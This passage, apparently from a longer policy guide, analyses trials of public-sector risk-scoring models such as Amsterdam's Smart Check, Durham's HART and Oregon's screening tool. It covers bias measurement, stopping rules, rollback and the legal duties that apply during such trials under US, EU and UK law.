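In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a model to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and visit the home without warning. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites a city official's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

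The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases as worth investigating, but in their ordinary work caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom to which the city gave unusual access.

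That gap changes what a score means. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases were worth investigating and only 7% of real applications are, the true odds are roughly

1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

which is a chance of about 9%. To flag only applications with a real chance of 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that past investigations and new applications differ only in how many are worth investigating. But it shows how easily such a model can flag far too many people.

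### The tests before the pilot

The city did more testing than most. In what it called a pre-pilot, it ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias, which agencies rarely do before they replace people with a model.

To measure bias, the city had to choose among several definitions. Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show how much the choice matters:

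| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the one in the third row, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If an agency's stopping rule is only "stop if the model is biased", it puts off choosing a measure until the results are in, when everyone can see which one gives the answer they prefer.

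By the city's measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

The city then reweighted the training data. A common method is to weight cases so that the share worth investigating is the same in each group. Suppose the share was 60 of 100 among non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 among Western ones, or 52.5% overall. Among non-Western applicants, each of the 60 cases worth investigating gets a weight of 0.88 and each of the other 40 a weight of 1.19. Among Western applicants, the weights are 1.17 for the 45 cases worth investigating and 0.86 for the other 55. Both weighted shares are then 52.5%, and the model is less likely to treat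 facts associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of risk. Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions, and the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

Lighthouse found that the reweighted model was harder on full-time parents than the original. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to, say, migrant women, and that this bias would be hard to detect.

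### The live pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse, the model screened every incoming application from June to August. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the pilot began in April.

Investigations mostly increased, although the aim was to reduce them, and they were about as likely as before to find something worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised, but finds the reversal harder to explain.

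Chance may partly explain why the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, chance would do so only about one time in 30. This may be why Openresearch.amsterdam calls the city's bias analysis inconclusive while Lighthouse reports that new biases had emerged.

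The two accounts also differ on whether the model worked. Openresearch.amsterdam says it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. That is hard to reconcile with more investigations and an unchanged success rate, which together mean more people went through investigations that found nothing. Lighthouse's account is stronger because it is based on counts of right and wrong flags that the city produced from its own data.

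The city could not settle the matter because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a human would review the same applications. Both accounts could be true, since *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, says that an employee checked each flagged application to see whether it deserved an investigation. But that employee knew the model had flagged the application, so the check did not show what a caseworker would have decided alone. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers who saw no flags, it would have had about 800 decisions made with the model and about 800 made without it, all from the same months.

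### The end of Smart Check

Lighthouse's analysis says the city shelved the pilot in late November 2023, but its overview of the same investigation, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the end to autumn 2024. The city's records support the earlier date. The register says the model's use ended in September 2023. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project that November and that the city council agreed on 17 April, which must be in 2024. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024) dates that report to July 2024, so the project had ended before that autumn.

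The alderman's stated reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The team did not think this was enough to scrap the model, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. His request was realistic. If the model wrongly flags about a tenth of applicants, the city would need around 3,500 applications to estimate the difference in that rate between men and women to within two percentage points. Collecting them would have taken between seven and 11 months at the pilot's pace, and testing for differences between smaller groups would have taken longer. But no amount of testing can provide certainty, so an agency that requires it will eventually stop using every model, and would have to stop relying on any caseworker it tested by the same standard.

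The decision was still defensible on other grounds. The model was meant to reduce investigations but had increased them, and the city had given up the comparison that could have shown any advantage. Continuing to look for an advantage would have meant investigating more people needlessly. The city's earlier mistake was to launch the pilot without a comparison group or set limits on the number of investigations and the gaps between groups. The number of flags alone would have been reason to pause within weeks.

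Others had advised stopping much sooner. In March 2022, the Participatieraad, a council of benefit recipients and their representatives, told the city to abandon the project because it objected to using so much personal data to find a few irregularities. The city removed some variables, including age, and went ahead. In November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending the project, partly because the city had not shown that it needed the model. These objections concern whether the city should score applicants at all, so better results would not have answered them. An agency should settle that question before it designs a trial.

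The city went back to its old screening, which it had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Its promised report on bias among caseworkers has been postponed several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, describes going back as a decision in its own right, "which in itself has characteristics like bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

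### Durham, Oregon and Michigan

Police in Durham, in north-east England, stopped using their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet legal and ethical requirements, according to Thompson (2022), *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. HART classed people under arrest as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending within two years, and those rated high risk could not join a rehabilitation programme that let people avoid prosecution. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* had already pointed out that the model would need frequent refreshing.

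HART's results would have given the force another reason to stop. In a study of people arrested in 2016 and 2017, the model put 53.8% in the right category, hardly better than the 52.2% for custody officers. That comparison is more telling than a coin flip, which *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, by the campaign group Fair Trials, uses instead. The coin flip understates the model's accuracy, because random guessing among the three categories would get only about a third right. The force published the study's result in January 2022, more than a year after the date it gives for stopping. Fair Trials says that the force had by then used the tool on 12,200 people, and that use continued until 2021, which conflicts with the force's date.

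Oregon's child-protection agency stopped using its scores for a reason that doesn't fit neatly under any of the four grounds. Its Safety at Screening Tool, inspired by Allegheny County's, gave hotline staff two scores from 1 to 4 for each child, one for the chance of a new investigation within two years and one for the chance of removal from home. In May 2022 the agency emailed staff that it would drop the tool at the end of June. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the email described the aim as reducing disparities in who gets investigated. The email came weeks after the Associated Press, which published that article, had reported racial disparities in the Allegheny tool's recommendations. An agency spokesman told Willamette Week, in *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (2022), that press coverage had played no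 part and that the scores could not fit into the agency's new screening procedure.

A stopping rule would have made the reason easier to judge. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief* lists results that the agency expected by December 2019, such as fewer investigations of low-risk reports, but not what the agency would do if it didn't get them. The agency also expected fewer dismissed reports to lead to an investigation or a removal within two years, but this could not have been measured by then because the tool was introduced only in December 2018. The brief also states that the tool's effect would be hard to isolate, because the agency was merging its local hotlines into one and hiring about 70% of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare.

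By contrast, the agency paused the pilot of a second model because the data were inadequate. That model was a tool to help decide when foster children could go home. In 2025 the Oregon Department of Human Services told legislators that it was still refining the tool.

Hospitals can get a warning much faster. The University of Michigan's hospital used a commercial model to alert staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, it paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later showed that alerts had also increased elsewhere. Across the hospitals studied, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first Covid-19 case, although the number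 of patients fell by 35%. The researchers did not test whether the alerts were accurate, but the hospital did not need to know that before pausing them, because nurses who get too many alerts may start to ignore even the correct ones.

The alerts later returned, and the hospital eventually replaced the model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four health systems, including Michigan's, that had adjusted a new version to their own past patients. The old version kept scoring patients in the background, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one.

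### Rolling back

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model or to the procedure used before the model. The county should rehearse a rollback before launch, because the people doing it will be in a hurry.

To stop using the scores, the county first hides them everywhere they appear. Besides removing the numbers from the screen, it has to reorder any list sorted by risk and collect printed copies, such as last month's list on a clipboard in the outreach van. Staff will still remember some scores, and others will remain in case notes, so the log should record the exact time of the change. Unless the calculation itself is the problem, the county should keep calculating the scores without showing them to staff, because it will need them to find the fault and test the repair.

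Next the county chooses a replacement for the model. An earlier version is a good choice if the fault is in the new version's code, but not if the jail has stopped sending bookings from one police district, since both versions use the same records. To restore an earlier version, the county needs its code, its parameters and the definitions of its inputs, and should check that it reproduces a few hundred of its old scores exactly. Otherwise the county goes back to the old procedure, such as referrals from jail staff or a simple count of last year's bookings. The count also needs the jail's data, so the county should have at least one method that works without a computer.

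An agency can return to its old procedure only if staff know how to use it. In Oregon, most of the new hotline's staff were new to child welfare and learned to screen reports using the tool. If the agency had needed to switch it off in 2019, few of them would have had experience working without it. An agency can avoid this problem by training staff on the old procedure first and by hiding the scores for a few days every few months. It can also use those days to see how much staff have come to depend on the scores.

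Then the county has to find the people whom the faulty scores affected. Suppose the fault lasted two months, and on corrected lists 60 of the 200 places would have gone to other people. Those other people should get the next visits, if they still want them. The 60 who took their places have lost nothing and can keep any help they are getting. A police force or a fraud team should also tell people that a faulty score contributed to their investigation, and reconsider any decision that followed. In Durham, this would have meant looking for people who missed the rehabilitation programme because HART wrongly rated them high risk. Fair Trials has asked the force how many people it prosecuted after HART assessments. An agency can answer that question only if it records which score each official saw.

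The county should also write down the conditions for a restart, or a pause may continue after people have forgotten the reason for it. Someone must have found the cause of the problem, and a second analyst must have tested the repair. The model should then run in shadow mode for a month and produce a list that passes the original checks, and the monitoring board should give its advice before the county uses the scores again. If the county has not met these conditions within, say, six months, the pause becomes permanent. Any trial must also record the pause, because people who joined during it received something different from everyone else.

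### The cost of stopping wrongly

Stopping use of the scores can also harm people. On the figures used earlier, visits guided by a sound model prevent 12 bookings a month and visits guided by the old method prevent 8.4, so pausing a sound model leads to 3.6 more bookings a month. If a fault has filled the list with people whose untreated risk is only 20%, visits to them prevent 4.8 bookings a month, so continuing with the faulty model also leads to 3.6 more bookings a month than the old method would.

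Write S for the monthly cost of pausing a sound model and F for the monthly cost of continuing with a faulty one. The county does better to pause if the chance of a fault is greater than

S / (S + F)

Here F and S are equal, so the agency should pause once a fault is more likely than not. If wrong scores led to wrongful investigations and F were ten times S, the agency should pause once the chance of a fault reached about 9%. A fraud team therefore needs a more sensitive stopping rule than an outreach team, even if their models are equally accurate.

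The formula assumes that the agency knows how well its old procedure works, but often it doesn't. Amsterdam at least knew something about the bias in the procedure it was returning to. In the Colorado trial, children seem to have come to less harm when social workers could see the scores, although the evidence was borderline. A county that withdrew a similar tool because of a newspaper story about another county's model might be putting children at risk, and it would get no warning, because agencies rarely monitor the procedure they go back to. The invented county should therefore keep recording who gets visits and who has a booking after it hides the scores, and apply the same rules on harm to the old procedure.

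## What do law and official guidance require during a trial?

Calling a deployment a trial can reduce an agency's duties, but how much depends on where the agency is. A US federal agency can be excused from most of the checks that the White House otherwise requires. In the European Union, an agency's duties are reduced only if it gets official approval and, usually, the consent of the people it scores. In the United Kingdom, calling a deployment a trial makes very little difference to the agency's duties.

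### Experimental proportionality

Under European human rights law, a public body that intrudes on people's private lives must show that the intrusion is proportionate. This means showing that it has a legitimate aim, that the measure serves this aim without intruding more than necessary, and that the benefit justifies the burden on the people affected. An agency whose model predicts events over two years cannot show the benefit at launch.

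In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) suggest "experimental" proportionality, which would let public bodies use unproven algorithms "in a controlled and time-limited way" while the benefits are still uncertain and open to review. Their case study is HART, Durham police's model for predicting reoffending.

The idea has some merit, because nobody can learn how a model performs in live use without using it, and the officials who use it may not be accurate either. Durham also required custody officers to record their own forecast whenever they used the model, a precaution that Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot lacked. Oswald and colleagues add a checklist for police forces, ALGO-CARE, which covers, for example, whether officers keep their discretion, whether the force can regularly re-test the model's accuracy, and how people learn that an algorithm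 informed a decision about them. They would also bar algorithms from some decisions, such as those that affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

One objection is that the people harmed by the experiment never agreed to it. Someone whom HART wrongly rated high risk in 2017 lost the chance to avoid prosecution, and a better model in 2020 would not restore that chance. The model also had known weaknesses. On nearly 15,000 custody records from 2013, it was right 62.8% of the time, when its developers had expected 68.5%, and it identified 52.7% of the people who turned out to be high risk, against an expected 72.6%. According to Fair Trials, a 2017 study also included a warning that using postcodes could make the predictions self-fulfilling, by drawing police to the areas rated riskiest. Uncertainty about the benefits gives an agency a reason to run a trial, but it doesn't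 excuse the agency from considering risks that somebody has already pointed out.

Calling a trial "time-limited" also means little without an end date. The last outcomes in the study that compared HART with custody officers matured in October 2019, but the force says it kept using the model for almost another year. A rule that the trial had to end or get new approval once its first outcomes matured would have required an earlier decision.

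Someone independent would also have to decide when the experiment has gone on long enough. Of the four people who proposed experimental proportionality, one worked for Durham Constabulary and another for the University of Cambridge, whose statisticians had built the model with the force. Those ties don't make the argument wrong, but developers are badly placed to make this decision about their own experiment. Experimental proportionality is much easier to accept for a model that offers people voluntary help than for one that decides who faces prosecution.

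### The Bridges ruling

Two years later, a court considered a police trial of a different technology. South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, according to Doyle Clayton's *Court of Appeal* (2020). Cameras scanned people's faces and software compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, challenged two of the deployments. Both parties wanted guidance from the courts before police adopted the technology nationally, according to SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020).

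In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal described the deployments as part of "an ongoing trial" and still found them unlawful. Bridges won on three of five grounds. The force's use of the technology was not "in accordance with law", its data protection impact assessment was inadequate, and it had not complied with the public sector equality duty (Tomlinson, 2020, *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*).

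The first failure was that unclear rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. Even during a trial, an agency with a risk score should therefore write down whom it may score, what it may do with the result, and who may change either rule.

The equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. The Court of Appeal accepted that the duty does not require the impossible, but said that an agency must take reasonable steps to find out what it doesn't yet know. South Wales Police had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court did not excuse this on the grounds that the manufacturer had trade secrets to protect or that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it.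 The force breached the duty by failing to investigate, although the judges did not find that the software was biased. The Law Gazette reports that the breach covered the periods before, during and after the deployments.

If a model predicts outcomes over 12 months, an agency must wait for those outcomes to measure the model's live error rates for women and men. In the meantime, it can compare the error rates on past data, count how many women and men the live model flags, and plan to repeat the comparison once the outcomes are known. After Bridges, an agency in England or Wales would have a weak defence if it skipped these steps on the grounds that the trial was only a pilot.

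The ruling also shows that experimental proportionality could achieve little alone. Proportionality was one of the two grounds on which Bridges lost, so a more lenient version of that test would not have helped the police. They needed clear rules and evidence about bias, which the proposal would not have supplied.

Facial recognition differs from a risk score because it scans thousands of passers-by and an officer can usually tell within minutes whether a match is right. A court might accept looser rules for a model that uses an agency's existing records to offer help, but the equality duty applies to both systems.

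### American federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum's main safeguards cover only "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, people's rights or their access to housing. It presumes that some uses are high-impact, including police risk assessments of individuals and benefit fraud detection, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing.

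Before launching high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that compares it with the existing procedure. Someone who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. After launch, the agency must watch for harm and for changes in the data or the setting, train the staff who use the output, and offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". If the AI is not performing "at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to stop using it until the problem is fixed. The memorandum doesn't define that level, so an agency can comply without setting a numerical threshold for stopping.

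Pilots are exempt from these practices on four conditions. The pilot must be of limited scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer must certify it, people must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". An agency that wants to skip a practice in routine use needs a waiver, which is harder to get. The IRS (2026), in its *Policy for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance*, shows how one agency handles the two:

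| | Pilot | Waiver for routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Limited scale and duration | The practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations |
| Renewal | No fixed date | Every year |
| Disclosure under M-25-21 | The agency tracks certifications centrally | Report to OMB within 30 days, plus a public summary |
| Who approves it for the IRS | The IRS's own data board | Only the Treasury's chief AI officer |

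A pilot could therefore become a way to avoid the waiver rules, especially because M-25-21 sets no maximum length for pilots. The IRS has tightened the rules in one respect by presuming that any AI that influences which taxpayers it audits is high-impact, although OMB's list doesn't mention that use by name.

An agency might also argue that its model is not high-impact because a score shown to a caseworker is only one consideration among many, not the "principal basis" for a decision. But a score can improve or distort decisions without being their main basis. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet OMB lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact.

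Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the federal technology news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. The deadline evidently made some agencies act. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements and can be quicker than testing. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

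The IRS did not have everything in place either. Bracken reports that, after the audit that found missing testing documents, the agency promised impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was already using as of November 2026, seven months after the deadline. The auditors were still applying M-25-21 in September. A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers the purchase of large language models and does not change the rules on pilots.

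M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a pilot cannot sue an agency for breaking it. It also doesn't bind states or counties. The invented county would have to follow its state's law and federal civil rights law, and the Constitution would require it to use a fair procedure before taking a benefit away. Calling the project a trial can add to these duties. For example, if a university uses federal research money to evaluate the outreach, an ethics board may have to approve the study, although federal rules exempt some research on public benefit programmes.

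### The EU's AI Act

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and then postponed the part that matters most to agencies with risk scores. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The dates now run as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
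| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Each country should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and several kinds of police risk assessment. The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

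From December 2027, an agency that uses such a system will be a "deployer" with duties of its own under Article 26. It must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

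The Act excludes research and testing before launch, but Article 2 expressly says that this exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Such a test counts as a launch unless it meets the conditions of Article 60 or takes place in a regulatory sandbox. Under Article 60, a regulator must approve the test plan, although no reply within 30 days usually counts as approval. People must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and the agency must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. After a serious incident, the organisation running the test must fix the problem at once or suspend the test.

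These conditions protect people well, but they suit short tests better than tests of long-range predictions. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. If the invented county were in Europe and started on 1 January, it would have to stop using the scores by 31 December even with the extension, a month before the outcomes for its first list matured. It could still follow people's records afterwards if their consent covered that. This might be the better design, because the county would look at the results before using the scores again.

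Consent is harder to get for models that look for wrongdoing, because people who are cheating are unlikely to volunteer. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm anybody and the force must delete the personal data afterwards. A force whose model predicts reoffending over two years might therefore have to delete the records it needs to check the predictions.

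The amendment postponed the deployer's duties but not the chapter that contains Article 60. Until December 2027, an agency that simply launches a high-risk model therefore has fewer duties under the Act than one that registers a proper test, which gives agencies an incentive to skip the test. Agencies with older systems may have even longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make those systems comply. Whether or not an agency is running a trial, the EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data and restricts decisions made solely by computer.

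### British guidance and the Universal Credit test

The UK has no general AI law, but agencies are bound by the equality duty, and data protection law requires them to carry out an impact assessment before starting a high-risk use of personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on fully automated decisions but kept some safeguards, such as the right to contest them. Those safeguards do not apply when an official is meaningfully involved in the decision, which excludes many trials of risk scores.

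Two pieces of government guidance cover part of what the law leaves out, though neither has the force of the equality duty. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. Its template lists "beta/pilot" as one of the phases a tool can be in, so the standard covers tools on trial. Departments can withhold details that would help people commit fraud, and participation is voluntary for most local councils and police forces. The Magenta Book, the Treasury's guide to evaluation, tells departments to plan an evaluation before a policy begins.

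In 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the welfare system, was carrying out a "limited live test" of a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age. During a review, officials may ask for bank statements, and they can stop the payments of a claimant who does not reply. Because the test can affect people in this way, however few it selects, the equality duty applies from the first claim.

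An earlier DWP model shows why critics want more than assurances. The department used it to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department blacked out which age groups and nationalities the model picked too often, and it had not yet analysed race or sex. The charity called the department's approach "hurt first, fix later", while the department argued that the model raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a person always made the final decision.

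After Bridges, the department's argument is weak, because a human check does not replace an inquiry into bias. The department has a better reason to keep secret exactly what triggers a review, since publishing that would help people who cheat. But this reason does not justify hiding which groups the model treats worse, because a fraudster gains little from learning, for example, that it selects too many 60-year-olds.

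Waiting for outcomes is also a weak excuse for the DWP, because a review can establish within weeks whether a claim was wrong. The county, by contrast, has to wait a year for its bookings. The DWP's difficulty is selective labels, meaning that it learns whether a claim was wrong only if it reviews that claim.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, examined the department's wider approach in October 2026. *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) finds many of the right building blocks, including pilots that the department refines before expanding them. It concludes that the department should apply good practice more consistently and share what it learns across the organisation. Its examples include trials of jobcentre support and AI that produces staff training materials. The findings are encouraging about the department's ability to run experiments, but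 a mistaken review may interrupt a claimant's rent payments, a harm that poor training materials would not cause. General praise for "test and learn" can't establish that a fraud model is fair.

### What outsiders need to see

Journalists, claimants' advisers and auditors can check a trial only if the agency commits to a plan in advance. The most useful document is a protocol, published before any results are in, that lists the trial's purpose, start and end dates, number of cases, comparison group and main outcome. Without a published number of cases, the agency could call a trial "limited" whether it covered 500 claims or 500,000. If the agency also publishes its stopping rules, outsiders can use them to ask why a trial is still running.

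Secrecy has a cost even when it is justified, so an agency should decide separately about each kind of information:

| Information | What it lets outsiders check | Risk of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and stopping rules | Whether the agency kept to its plan | Very low |
| Results by group | Who bears the cost of mistakes | Low, if the groups are large enough to protect privacy |
| General types of data used | Whether the agency may use them and whether they are relevant | Usually low |
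| Exact inputs, weights and threshold | Whether an individual's score is right | High if people can change the inputs without changing their real situation |

How the last row applies depends on whether people could change the model's inputs to get the result they want. A resident can't rewrite last year's jail bookings to get an outreach visit, so the invented county could publish nearly everything. If a claimant could split savings between accounts to stay below a limit, the agency can show the full model to an auditor under a duty of confidence and publish the auditor's findings.

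An agency that reviews some claims at random makes gaming harder, because even someone who knows the model's rules may still be picked. The random reviews also give outsiders figures that they can't get in any other way. Suppose two groups have 100,000 claimants each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the model selects | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Selected claims that prove correct | 4,200 (70%) | 2,800 (70%) |
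| Correct claims in the whole group, estimated from random reviews | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of correct claims selected | 4.7% | 3.1% |

People in Group A whose claims are correct are 50% more likely to face a review than those in the other group, even though the model is right equally often about both groups. An agency that published only the model's success rate would appear fair. The agency can't work out this difference from the claims the model selected, because they don't show how many claims in each group are correct. Outsiders should therefore ask for the results of the random reviews as well as the model's success rate.

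Public lists of AI systems help only if they are complete. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires US agencies to report every high-impact use individually, even when it relies on a commercial product. But 65 of the 126 AI uses in the IRS's June 2025 inventory were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt as research, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits agencies for Congress. Some of that secrecy may be reasonable for a tax authority, but it means outsiders must rely on auditors who can see the full list.

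Announcing a trial late also reduces trust. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced, in a limited mode, an AI tool for managing air traffic around Washington. More than two dozen members of Congress asked the agency to pause the tool until it answered questions about safety testing and accountability. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (2026) reports that they wrote that some front-line staff had heard of the launch only days in advance or not at all. The tool may be safe, but the agency had to defend it after the launch instead of pointing to evidence published beforehand.

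Individuals need a route of appeal because statistics by group do not help them. It needs three parts that agencies often leave out: the person must know that a model contributed to the decision, someone who can change the decision must look at the facts afresh, and the agency must correct any wrong record so that next month's score doesn't repeat the mistake. British claimants can appeal against a decision to cut their benefit, but generally not against being chosen for a review, which is the step the model is used for. An agency running a trial could close that gap by letting people complain about selection and by telling everyone whether a model was used to select them once their review is over, when the information is of little use for gaming the system.

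The agency should also count the successful challenges each month and send the figures to whoever decides whether the trial continues. A low count is weak evidence that the model is working well, because many people don't know they can complain or are afraid of losing their income if they do. But if ten people in a month show that the model treated a late wage record as undeclared income, the agency has found a data fault long before an annual evaluation would.
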